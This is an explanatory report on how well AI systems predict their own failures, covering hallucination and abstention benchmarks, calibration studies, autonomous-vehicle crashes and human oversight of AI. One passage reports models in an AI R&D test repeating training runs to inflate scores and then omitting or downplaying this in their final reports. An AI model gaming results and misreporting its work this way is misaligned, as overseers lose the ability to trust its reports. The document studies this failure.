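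In the current version of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, v1.1, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score, 67, and the highest accuracy, 79%, so it must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. The table compares it with a hypothetical model that knows little and usually declines to answer.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Invented cautious model |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 79% | 10% |
| Wrong | 12% | 5% |
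| Declined or partly right | 9% | 85% |
| Hallucination rate | about 57% | about 6% |
| Wrong answers as a share of right and wrong ones | about 13% | about 33% |

The invented model has a far lower hallucination rate, but its answers are wrong more than twice as often. The real results show a similar pattern. Two versions of Gemini 4 have the lowest rates, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B is next at 8%, though it is tiny by current standards and presumably knows much less than Fable.

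Fable's rate of about 57% means that when it didn't give the right answer, it gave a wrong one more often than it declined or gave a partly right one. This isn't necessarily a bad policy under the test's scoring, where answering raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, but it would be bad for a user if a mistake does ten times as much harm as a right answer does good.

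The top score has risen from 4.8 to 67 since 2025. This understates the progress, because the current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores.

### What the grading argument leaves unexplained

Kalai and colleagues show that tests scored only on accuracy favor guessing, but they don't show how much of models' guessing these tests cause. Developers also have commercial reasons to avoid models that often decline to answer. Reward models that give confident replies higher scores would encourage guessing even if every public test penalized it. Changing the tests might therefore reduce guessing less than their argument implies.

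Stating the penalty for a wrong answer also makes a test less like ordinary use, as Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, because people rarely tell a chatbot how much harm a wrong answer would do them. A model could learn to decline to answer when a question mentions a penalty and keep guessing when it doesn't.

The argument is weakest for errors on easy tasks, where a model may have no uncertainty to express. If a model favors an answer by odds of 9 to 1, declining has a higher expected score, by the model's own estimate, only when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 9 points. For the most extreme of Li and colleagues' models on the car wash question, the penalty would have to be about a million points. New scoring could change such answers only if training on it also lowered the model's confidence in them.

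Kalai and colleagues also attribute these errors to causes other than grading. They suggest that models may fail trick questions, such as whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead, because such questions are rare in the training data. They think models miscount letters mainly because they are poorly suited to the task. DeepSeek-V3 was asked how many D's are in "DEEPSEEK" and told to answer only if it knew. In ten tries it answered 2 or 3, though there is only one. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from the same company, counts correctly by spelling the word out, so a better counting method fixed the error.

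Better grading could still have helped with DeepSeek-V3's answers, because they varied. A model that had learned to decline when its answers disagree could have declined here. Learning this would not have helped the 33 models that failed Wunderlich's car wash test on every try.

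## How well can AI systems predict their own failures?

A model can decline the questions it would get wrong only if it can estimate how likely it is to answer correctly. Most language models do this somewhat better than chance, but they greatly overestimate how often they will succeed. A user can ask for an estimate before a task to decide whether to start, midway to decide whether to stop, or afterward to decide whether to trust the result. The model gains information as it works, but its estimates don't reliably improve.

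### Before a task

In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta how likely they were to solve each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks, then compared these estimates with the models' attempts. They turned off extended reasoning so that models couldn't solve a task in their reasoning before giving the estimate.

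Every model overestimated its success rate. Most still gave higher estimates to tasks they could solve than to tasks they couldn't, with an AUROC above the chance level of 0.5. OpenAI's and Meta's more capable models were no less overconfident than their less capable ones. Anthropic's Claude models became steadily less overconfident as they became more capable. Their AUROC also seemed to improve, though most still had a lower AUROC than several GPT and Llama models.

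Barkan and colleagues then offered each model nine contracts in a row, each for one programming task. A model that accepted a contract earned $1 for a working program and lost $1 for a faulty one. The researchers showed it the outcome before the next offer. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve about half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average.

In this setup, overconfidence can keep a model from benefiting from its ability to tell tasks it can usually solve from tasks it usually can't. Suppose it gives itself an 80% chance of success on the first kind and 60% on the second. Both figures are above 50%, so it accepts every contract and breaks even. If it accepted only the half it rated at 80%, and could solve 65% of those, it would earn an average of 15 cents per contract offered. A model with perfect foresight would earn 50 cents.

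Claude Sonnet 3.5 accepted fewer contracts after seeing its failures, and by the fifth offer it was accepting about half. Its profits rose, although its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its estimates or its acceptance rate, and its profit stayed near zero. All the models made roughly rational decisions given their own estimates, so errors in those estimates cost them money. Even after repeated failures, every model expected to succeed more than half the time.

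### Midway through a task

Barkan and colleagues gave ten OpenAI and Anthropic models 499 software repairs from SWE-bench Verified. They asked each model to estimate its chance of success again after every tool call, such as opening a file or running a command. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. The researchers had expected a model's estimates to improve as it got further into a task.

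The Sonnet models' AUROC rose at first and then fell below where it had started. Early on, their confidence rose quickly on tasks they went on to solve, which helped separate successes from failures. Later, it also rose gradually on tasks they went on to fail. Most of the OpenAI models, by contrast, got better at separating the two as they worked. Models trained to reason before answering did no better than the others, and sometimes did worse.

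Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that a model's doubt can grow during a task without helping to predict which attempts will fail. They had three models attempt 100 software tasks, then showed the partial work to another copy of the same model and asked it to estimate the chance of success. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its actual success rate of 27%. Across the models, the estimates fell about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, and Claude's fell slightly more on those that succeeded.

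Gemini 3 Pro was a partial exception, since its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64 as the work went on. Confidence fell in this study but rose among the Sonnet models, perhaps because of how the request was worded. Kaddour and colleagues told the second copy to look for signs of confusion, which encourages doubt about any unfinished work.

### After a task

In the same study, the model gave estimates before the work began and after it was finished. In one version of the final estimate, the model had to search for bugs first.

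| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate afterward | AUROC before | AUROC afterward | AUROC after bug search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

All three models separated successes from failures slightly better before seeing the finished work than after. With only 100 tasks, none of these differences is statistically significant, but a likely explanation is that plausible code makes the models more confident. On a task involving a web browser's dark mode, one model first estimated a 45% chance of success, because the programmer would need to know the exact name of a setting. It raised its estimate to 82% after seeing a neat solution that in fact failed.

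Searching for bugs lowered the estimates, which brought them closer to the truth. But for GPT-5.2 Codex, they fell by about the same amount whether the work was right or wrong. Ordinary recalibration did much better, cutting the model's calibration error from 42 percentage points to 1. But the AUROC would still be 0.58, so the corrected estimates would be poor at distinguishing the third of the work that is right from the rest.

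Asking another company's model for a prediction wouldn't have helped much either. When the three models predicted before the work began whether a task would succeed, they agreed 87% of the time, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Overstated results can come from luck as well as from poor self-assessment. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by the research group Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a new way of training language models. The researchers compared the results with a recent human method that neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of that method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training, and Claude Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs, which can make a useless method look good by chance.

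In the transcripts, both models recognized that the repeated runs would inflate their scores. Claude Fable 5 described them as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", meaning saved versions of the model that happened to score well. Its final report mentioned the repeats only in passing, and GPT-5.6 Sol's didn't mention them. Owen and Bye can't tell whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behavior. Someone who read only the reports would have missed a problem that the models had identified.

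### Questions that nobody can answer

Some questions are unanswerable, however capable the model. If a vet prescribes a drug at 5 milligrams per kilogram and the owner asks how much to give the dog, the model should ask what the dog weighs. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) collects 20 sets of questions that include cases like this, along with false premises, outdated information and problems nobody has solved. It counts a response as abstaining if the response expresses doubt, asks for more information or points out what is wrong with the question.

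None of the 20 models abstained reliably on all the sets. Size made almost no difference. Llama models with 8 billion and 405 billion parameters got similar average scores. A small language model graded the answers and agreed with human graders 88% of the time, so small differences between models' scores mean little.

Training models to reason made them worse at declining to answer when they should. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models they were built from, and found that correct abstention dropped by 24% on average. It dropped even in mathematics and science, where reasoning training improves accuracy most. The researchers made problems in these subjects unanswerable by deleting the facts needed to solve them and keeping the final question. The reasoning models often invented the missing facts.

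Letting one of these models reason longer raised its accuracy on answerable problems but left abstention unchanged or worse. The written reasoning contained more expressions of doubt than the final answers. This fits the explanation that rewarding only correct answers in training encourages guessing. In another family of models, abstention improved on most kinds of question early in post-training, then got worse after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

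### Is the information missing or just unreported?

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, published in 2022 by Saurav Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced a measure called P(IK), for "probability that I know". According to Kaddour and colleagues, the paper showed that models could predict which questions they would answer correctly. Kirichenko and colleagues say it also showed that, with a suitable prompt, larger models gave better-calibrated estimates of whether an answer was right. A model's ordinary answers may therefore leave out information that it has about its own reliability.

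Researchers look for such information with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict something, such as whether an answer is right, from a model's internal activity. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, asked a very small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did. The model answered "yes" every time, so it was right 50% of the time, but a probe separated valid conclusions from invalid ones with an AUROC of 0.96.

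Most of this information was present in the model's output probabilities. The model favored "yes" over "no" less strongly when a conclusion was invalid, and the strength of this preference distinguished valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.89. However, the preference was never weak enough to change the answer to "no". When the researchers required a stronger preference before counting an answer as "yes", accuracy rose to 81%. In a model with 8 billion parameters, the probe's AUROC was only 0.008 higher than that of the output probabilities.

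On a different task, the model had to check where an ant would end up after a long series of moves on a grid. The probe's AUROC was 0.58 and that of the output probabilities was 0.54, so there seemed to be almost no information for better reporting to recover.

Several studies find that probes are better calibrated than the confidence a model states in words. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) trained probes on models that predict world events, and the probes were much better calibrated than the percentages the models stated. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the same advantage in all three subject areas it covers. In most layers, probes were also better calibrated after the model had worked out its answer than before.

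A probe's better calibration is weak evidence of hidden knowledge, though. Training a probe on thousands of answers marked right or wrong includes a form of recalibration, and recalibrating the model's stated percentages on the same answers might close much of the gap. AUROC gives a fairer comparison because recalibration generally leaves it unchanged. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) found no advantage for internal activity on multiple-choice questions, where it separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.62 for recalibrated output confidence.

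A probe can also detect an error without predicting whether it will lead to a wrong answer. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted wrong intermediate results in chains of arithmetic. In all five model versions they tested, probes distinguished altered chains from clean ones with an AUROC above 0.98. But the same probes did little better than chance at predicting which altered chains would end in a wrong answer. The models' stated confidence didn't help either, because it collapsed to two values and the error rate was about the same at both.

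The evidence that models have information they don't report is therefore strongest when the model has already done the relevant work, as with the logical conclusions. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) gives another example, in which reasoning models answer a problem even though their internal activity indicates that it has no solution. When a task is beyond the model, it may have little to report. Most of the probe studies used small models whose internal activity anyone can inspect, so they don't show which explanation fits the overconfident coding agents.

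### How people compare

People overestimate their abilities too. In the best-known study, published in 1999, the psychologists Justin Kruger and David Dunning gave Cornell students tests of logic, grammar and humor. The lowest-scoring quarter ranked at about the 12th percentile on average but placed themselves at about the 62nd. Kruger and Dunning argued that people who lack a skill also lack what they need to notice their mistakes, an idea now called the Dunning–Kruger effect.

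Critics point out that the same pattern can appear even if low scorers are no worse than anyone else at judging themselves. Suppose everyone guesses they are at the 65th percentile. The bottom quarter, whose true average is between the 12th and 13th percentiles, will overestimate by about 52 points, while the top quarter will underestimate by about 22. Luck adds to the effect. Some people land in the bottom quarter after an unusually bad test, which makes their self-estimates look more inflated than they are.

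Gilles Gignac and Marcin Zajenkowski tried to avoid these problems in a 2020 study of intelligence and found little sign of the effect, but a 2021 study by Rachel Jansen and colleagues found that low scorers were somewhat worse at judging whether their answers were right. The effect is probably real but smaller than the original figures suggest. It is also of little use for comparing people with AI, because it concerns how people rank themselves against others rather than whether they can tell which of their own answers are wrong.

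More direct comparisons don't show that people are generally better than AI systems at predicting their own performance. Barkan and colleagues cite a study by Cash and colleagues in which people and language models predicted how well they would do at trivia and at interpreting drawings. The models' predictions were usually at least as accurate as people's. In another study they cite, by Xu and colleagues, question difficulty affected the models' calibration less than people's. Both studies found that many models were more overconfident after answering than before.

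People may be better than some models at noticing bad reasoning. In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) asked people and models to grade math solutions with a valid final answer but a flaw in the steps, such as a missing or circular argument. People caught the flaw 74.5% of the time, close to the 80.8% of problems they could solve themselves. GPT-5 caught it 51.6% of the time, although it solves nearly all such problems. The best model, Claude Fable 5, caught it 83.4% of the time.

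Models often solved the problem themselves, found that the answers matched, and then overlooked or excused the bad step. In one case, GPT-6 Astra gave full marks to a circular solution after crediting the student with an equation that the student hadn't written. The comparison somewhat favors people, because they graded only grade-school problems. The models also graded harder problems and did worse on those. The participants were also judging other people's work, which may be easier than doubting their own.

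Margondai and colleagues write that human experts typically know the boundaries of their competence, but give no data for this. The best support is *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026), a test of 405 questions that involve predicting the results of recent experiments in physics, biology and chemistry from descriptions of them. The researchers used papers published after March 2025, to keep the results out of the models' training data, and gave the models no web access.

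The 15 models got between 14% and 26% of the questions right, and experts working in their own specialties got about 20%. The models and experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how feasible it was to predict each result without running the experiment. The experts were right about 5% of the time on questions they gave the lowest rating and about 80% of the time on those they gave the highest. The models were right about 20% of the time whatever feasibility rating they gave, and their confidence ratings were no more informative.

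The experts were 80% accurate on the questions to which they gave the highest rating, but 20% accurate overall. If their accuracy was at least 5% at every rating level, they gave the highest rating to at most a fifth of the questions. Those are the questions on which a laboratory could use a prediction instead of an experiment, and the models' ratings could not be used to find such questions.

The models also did better on questions that the experts rated as more feasible, and the experts' ratings predicted the models' mistakes better than the models' own ratings did. This is good evidence of a human advantage, but only for specialists judging questions in their own fields, against models no newer than GPT-5.2. There is no similar comparison for long programming tasks, because Barkan and colleagues considered it too expensive to have people do them.

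## What happens when people rely on a system past its limits?

AI systems are poor at predicting their own failures, so their users often have to judge when to rely on them. Developers of self-driving cars list the conditions in which their systems should work, but office workers who use a chatbot have no such list and often misjudge which tasks it can do well.

### Operational design domains

An automated driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions its developer built it for, including the roads, speeds and weather. After a fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, the National Transportation Safety Board, a US agency that investigates accidents, examined the domain of Uber's test cars. According to its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the cars could drive themselves only on routes Uber had mapped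 in advance. Uber limited them to 45 miles per hour and kept them off highways and out of heavy rain and snow, but let them drive at night.

A car also needs a fallback for when it leaves its domain or a part fails. Uber's cars sounded an alert before the end of a mapped route and slowed gradually if the person in the driver's seat didn't take over. A robotaxi has nobody in that seat. To count as "Level 4" under the definitions of SAE International, an engineering standards body, it has to manage its own failures and bring itself to a safe stop.

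A self-driving car's written domain is only a rough guide to its competence, because the domain can list streets and weather but not everything that might happen on those streets. If something unforeseen happens on a mapped street on a clear night, the car is still inside its domain, so nothing triggers its fallback.

### The Uber crash, second by second

On March 18, 2018, Elaine Herzberg, 49, was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe where there was no crosswalk. A Volvo controlled by Uber's software was approaching at about 44 miles per hour. Its radar detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing how it classified her.

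| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switching between vehicle and unknown object | Switching between the two predictions above |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
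| 1.5 | Unknown object | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

The software never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software also discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's classification, so each change made Herzberg look like a new object with no history of movement, though she was walking steadily across the road. When a classification lasted long enough to give her a history, the software assumed that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would follow the lane.

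The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to wait one second before braking in such cases, so that false alarms would not cause violent maneuvers, and it did not alert the operator during that second. When the second ended, the software could not avoid the crash within its braking limits, and Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an impact. It sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour.

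The car had enough time to stop. It was about 243 feet away 3.9 seconds before impact, and even within Uber's limits on how hard and how suddenly it could brake, it needed only about 140 feet. The system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

The operator could have made up for the software's mistake, but she was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down six seconds before the impact and up again about one second before it. She was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving. The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

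Yet about 19 minutes earlier, she had taken control within three seconds when the system alerted her that it was disengaging. Without an alert, she didn't keep watching the system. The NTSB treats this lapse as a typical effect of automation complacency, the loss of attention that comes from supervising a machine that usually works. She had completed the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and Uber's fleet had covered it about 50,000 times.

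Uber had also removed other protections. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of operators per car from two to one (Fortune, 2019). It had arranged for the Volvo's own emergency braking to switch off whenever Uber's software was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Volvo's braking system avoided the collision in 17 and slowed the car to under 10 miles per hour in the other three, though Volvo assumed in the simulation that the sensors worked perfectly.

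### When the fallback does the harm

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. Then it started moving again with her trapped underneath and dragged her about 20 feet, at up to roughly 7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Exponent, an engineering firm that investigated the collision for Cruise's lawyers, found that the software had misclassified the impact as a collision with the side of the car. It was programmed to pull over after a side collision, which is normally sensible because a car stopped in a lane is a hazard. The software had briefly detected the woman's legs but did not track them or recognize that a person was under the car.

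Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision. California had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits, partly because regulators accused the company of withholding information about the dragging. The case shows a weakness of safe stops: a car needs an accurate picture of the situation to choose a safe response, and a car in trouble may not have one.

### Asking a person and getting the wrong answer

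A Waymo robotaxi in Austin, Texas, did detect that it needed help. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the incident. On the morning of January 12, 2026, a school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. The empty robotaxi, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop. It sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the robotaxi drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, and nobody was hurt.

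Waymo cars had illegally passed school buses before. By early December 2025 the Austin school district knew of 20 cases that school year, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses*. Waymo blamed a software fault that could make its cars slow or stop for a bus and then continue. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the company updated the software by November 17. The remote worker's mistake came two months later, and a software fix for the car would not necessarily have prevented it.

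In November 2026 federal regulators opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. Most of the reported incidents had happened after it, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*. The incidents clearly did not stop, but the fix may still have reduced their rate, because the period after it was much longer and Waymo's service was growing.

Waymo has had similar trouble with roadworks. On November 5, 2026, three of its cars drove into a construction closure on a freeway near San Francisco. Six days later, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company from the state's freeways, citing repeated cases of this kind (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). Waymo had already recalled nearly 4,000 cars in June over the risk of driving into construction zones. It has since recalled all 4,488 of its cars for entering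 closed freeway lanes and for failing to stay stopped when police signal by hand (Rivers, 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). The state's ban in effect narrowed the cars' operational design domain to better match their competence.

Despite these failures, Waymo's overall safety record is very good. The company reports 0.71 crashes with an injury per million miles through March 2026, compared with 3.91 for human drivers in the same areas. An update covering 270 million miles through June reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury and 95% fewer with a serious injury. Waymo did the analysis itself, but it used crash reports required by federal regulators and methods from peer-reviewed papers. The choice of method alone is unlikely to explain differences this large.

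The human figures exclude freeways, though, so they can't show how Waymo's cars compare with people there. Crash statistics also leave out illegal passes of school buses unless someone gets hurt. A robotaxi can therefore be much safer than the average driver and still make mistakes people would expect a learner to avoid, much as KataGo can beat any professional and still lose its circular groups of stones.

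### Consultants and the wrong task for GPT-4

In office work, no one has marked out in advance which tasks an AI system can handle. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues studied the effects of this in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a field experiment with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. The journal version came out in 2026, but the consultants used the 2023 version of GPT-4, which is several generations behind current models.

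The researchers randomly assigned consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short training session on using it. Some of the consultants did 18 connected tasks that suited GPT-4, such as proposing ideas for a new shoe and writing marketing copy for it. Those with GPT-4 completed about 12% more tasks, worked about 25% faster, and produced work that graders rated considerably higher.

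The other consultants had to advise a fictional company on which of its brands to invest in. The researchers designed this task to be beyond GPT-4's abilities. The right answer depended on details in interview notes, although a spreadsheet seemed to contain everything needed. About 84% of the consultants without AI got it right, and the share was 19 percentage points lower among those with GPT-4.

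Consultants who received training before using GPT-4 were right about 60% of the time, compared with about 70% for those who used it without training. This may be because the training made them more willing to use the model, though the experiment can't establish this. GPT-4 also made the recommendations more persuasive, whether or not they were correct, so a manager would have had a harder time spotting the bad ones.

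The 19 points measure the harm on one task that the researchers picked because the model would fail it. They don't measure how often consultants run into such tasks, and a current model might well solve this one. The more durable finding is that many skilled professionals, working on the kind of problem they solve for a living, accepted a wrong answer they could probably have avoided by working alone.

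### Why people misjudge the boundary

If a colleague can solve a difficult calculus problem, you can safely assume they can also add up a restaurant bill. People make similar inferences about AI systems, but those inferences are much less reliable.

Keyon Vafa, Ashesh Rambachan and Sendhil Mullainathan measured these inferences in a 2024 study, *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* They showed people how a respondent had answered one question and asked whether the same respondent would get another question right. They collected about 19,000 such judgments across 79 kinds of task. People's inferences followed patterns that a small language model could learn to predict, but the abilities of large language models did not fit those patterns well.

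The researchers then calculated how models would perform on the questions people would choose to give them. When mistakes had serious consequences, more capable models such as GPT-4 could do worse than smaller ones. People who see a model answer many questions well are more likely to trust it on others, including some it gets wrong. They see a weaker model fail more often, so they are more selective about what they ask it. Because the researchers predicted people's choices instead of observing people at work, the result shows a risk but not how often it occurs.

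The same inference also leads people to underestimate AI systems. The economists Bnaya Dreyfuss and Raphaël Raux found that when an AI fails a task that is easy for humans, people treat the failure as strong evidence that it is bad in general, as it would be if a person failed. Someone who sees a chatbot recommend walking to the car wash may therefore stop using it for work it does well.

People also judge an answer by how it is written. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2025), Mark Steyvers and colleagues showed people answers from language models and asked how likely each was to be correct. People overestimated the accuracy of the models' ordinary answers. Longer explanations made them more confident, but the answers were no more accurate and people were no better at telling right ones from wrong ones.

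People usually need some knowledge of a subject to explain it fluently and at length, so such an explanation is a reasonable sign of a person's competence. A language model can easily produce one on any subject. When Steyvers and colleagues changed the wording to reflect the model's own confidence, for example by opening with "I am not sure", people estimated more accurately how likely its answers were to be correct. This method depends on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy, and models are often overconfident.

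### A model of uneven reliability

Gans (2026), in *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, explains why average scores can mislead users even if nobody misreads the answers. In this economic model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the right answers only at scattered points. Between two of these points, its output is the best estimate from the answers on either side.

Gans illustrates this with a bridge that alternates between safe 2-meter spans and dangerous 8-meter ones. The average span is 5 meters, but 80% of the distance across is on the long spans, so the average span under a walker's feet is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 meters. Statisticians call this the inspection paradox. A user who can tolerate an average of 6 meters would accept the bridge based on the 5-meter average, but should refuse it because the average they would experience is 6.8 meters.

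The full model makes the same point with random gaps. If the known points are at positions a and b, the expected squared error at a task x between them is

(x − a)(b − x) / (b − a)

The expected squared error is zero at the known points and largest in the middle of a gap between them, where it equals a quarter of the gap's length. If there is one known point per unit of distance on average, a randomly placed task falls in a gap that averages two units, because long gaps take up more of the line. The expected squared error for such a task is 1/3.

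Suppose that using the AI is worthwhile only where the squared error is below 0.25. A user who can't see the gaps should not use it at all, because the average squared error is above that threshold, while one who can see them should use it throughout every gap shorter than one unit and near the ends of longer ones. All of the AI's value in this example therefore comes from knowing where it works. Doubling the number of known points would halve the average error, but the typical task would still fall in a gap twice as long as the average one.

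The inspection paradox is probably less of a problem in practice than in Gans's bridge model. It arises when a test gives every gap equal weight, however many tasks the gap contains. A test that samples tasks the way users do would include the right share of hard ones. People also ask many questions about common subjects, where training data is dense, so fewer of their questions may fall in the long gaps than Gans assumes. The argument for showing users where a system is reliable doesn't depend on either point.

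### When human checking helps

The usual safeguard is to keep a person in charge, which can fall short because people and AI together often do worse than the better of the two alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone found this on average in a 2024 review of 106 experiments. The combination tended to beat both when people were better at the task than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. A likely reason is that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

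Expertise does not fully protect people from a system's errors. In a 2023 study by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated mammograms after seeing a suggested rating that they believed came from an AI. Very experienced radiologists gave the correct rating 82% of the time when the suggestion was right, but only 45% of the time when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%. The radiologists had the same images in both cases and could have ignored the suggestion.

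Checking works best when it is much easier than doing the task and doesn't depend on the AI's account of it. A lawyer can look up whether a cited case exists, and a programmer can run a test. But the consultants could check GPT-4's recommendation only by going through the interview notes, which was most of the work.

The checker also needs enough time and information. Uber's operator would have had several seconds if she had been watching, but the alert left her a fifth of a second. The Waymo worker had time but still gave a wrong answer about a bus in another state. Remote help can also run out when many cars need it at once. According to KQED's *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*, Waymo's cars blocked streets across San Francisco during a power cut in December 2025, and the company had to suspend service. Waymo said its cars can treat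 a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but so many sent requests for confirmation that the replies were delayed.

One simple remedy is to have people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested this and similar designs in 2021, including one that made people wait for the AI's suggestion. People accepted wrong suggestions less often with these designs than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation right away. But they tended to give the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, which makes it hard to persuade people to use those designs.

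## Can a system be made to detect its own limits?

Developers can build systems that detect some of their own errors. People can't check everything a system does, so it helps a great deal if the system can pick out the cases that need checking. The four main kinds of method are detecting unfamiliar inputs, comparing several answers to the same question, outputting a set of possible answers (conformal prediction), and training a model with rewards for expressing doubt or declining to answer. An error that a system repeats every time is the hardest to catch, because it looks as consistent as a correct answer. Catching it usually takes outside information, such as similar questions with known answers.

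### What a warning is worth

Suppose a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong. If its 200 least confident cases contain 70 of the errors, handing those cases to a person leaves 30 errors in the other 800, an error rate of 3.75%. If its confidence is uninformative, the 200 cases contain about 20 errors, and the error rate among the rest is still about 10%.

This is selective answering. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) measures it by coverage, the share of cases the system answers, and selective risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. In the first example, coverage is 80% and selective risk is 3.75%. Developers need both figures because a system could avoid all mistakes by answering nothing.

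The system was right on 130 of the 200 cases it handed over, so checking those 130 was wasted effort. If the person checking makes no mistakes, the 200 checks prevent 70 errors. That is worthwhile if preventing one error is worth more than about three checks. If the system's confidence gave no indication of which answers were wrong, preventing one error would have to be worth more than ten checks.

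### Detectors of unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector gives each input a score for how familiar it looks. Developers calculate the score for a set of familiar examples, choose a threshold that accepts, say, 95% of them, and flag any later input that scores below it. The detector therefore flags 5% of familiar inputs by mistake. If 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and the detector catches 80 of them, it will also wrongly flag 495 of the 9,900 familiar ones.

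Many detectors take their score from a classifier trained only to sort familiar inputs. An early one uses the classifier's highest softmax probability. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) dates this method to 2016. The method fails where the classifier's confidence grows with distance from the training data, as it can in ReLU networks.

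Softmax also ignores how high the class scores are overall. The energy score, from 2020, takes this into account. It is the negative logarithm of the sum of the scores' exponentials, so it is −2.4 for scores of 2, 1 and 0 but 97.6 for scores of −98, −99 and −100.

A method from 2018 uses the network's internal activity instead. It finds the center of each class's training examples in the layer before the output. It then measures a new input's distance from the nearest center, allowing for how widely the examples spread in each direction.

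Li, Lu and colleagues argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) that none of these scores measures unfamiliarity. Low confidence means several classes fit about equally well. A large distance means the input has unusual features, but the network has learned only features that help it separate its own classes.

They showed this with a network that could tell airplanes, cats and trucks apart with 95% accuracy. When they gave it pictures of dogs, its internal activity was almost the same as for cats, because nothing in its training had required it to distinguish the two. The distance score separated the dogs from the familiar pictures with an AUROC of 0.54, barely better than chance.

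An image classifier's confidence can be a poor guide to whether a picture is familiar. Confidence is often low for familiar pictures that contain several objects, because more than one label fits, and high for some unfamiliar pictures. Li, Lu and colleagues tested common uncertainty scores on 14 image classifiers, with thresholds set to accept 95% of familiar pictures. On average, the scores also accepted more than 60% of unfamiliar ones.

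This criticism matters less if the aim is to avoid errors rather than to detect unfamiliar inputs. It makes sense to hand a person a photograph that fits several labels, even if it is a familiar kind, and a system may handle an unfamiliar input well. But neither kind of score can reliably catch the mistake when a classifier labels a dog "cat".

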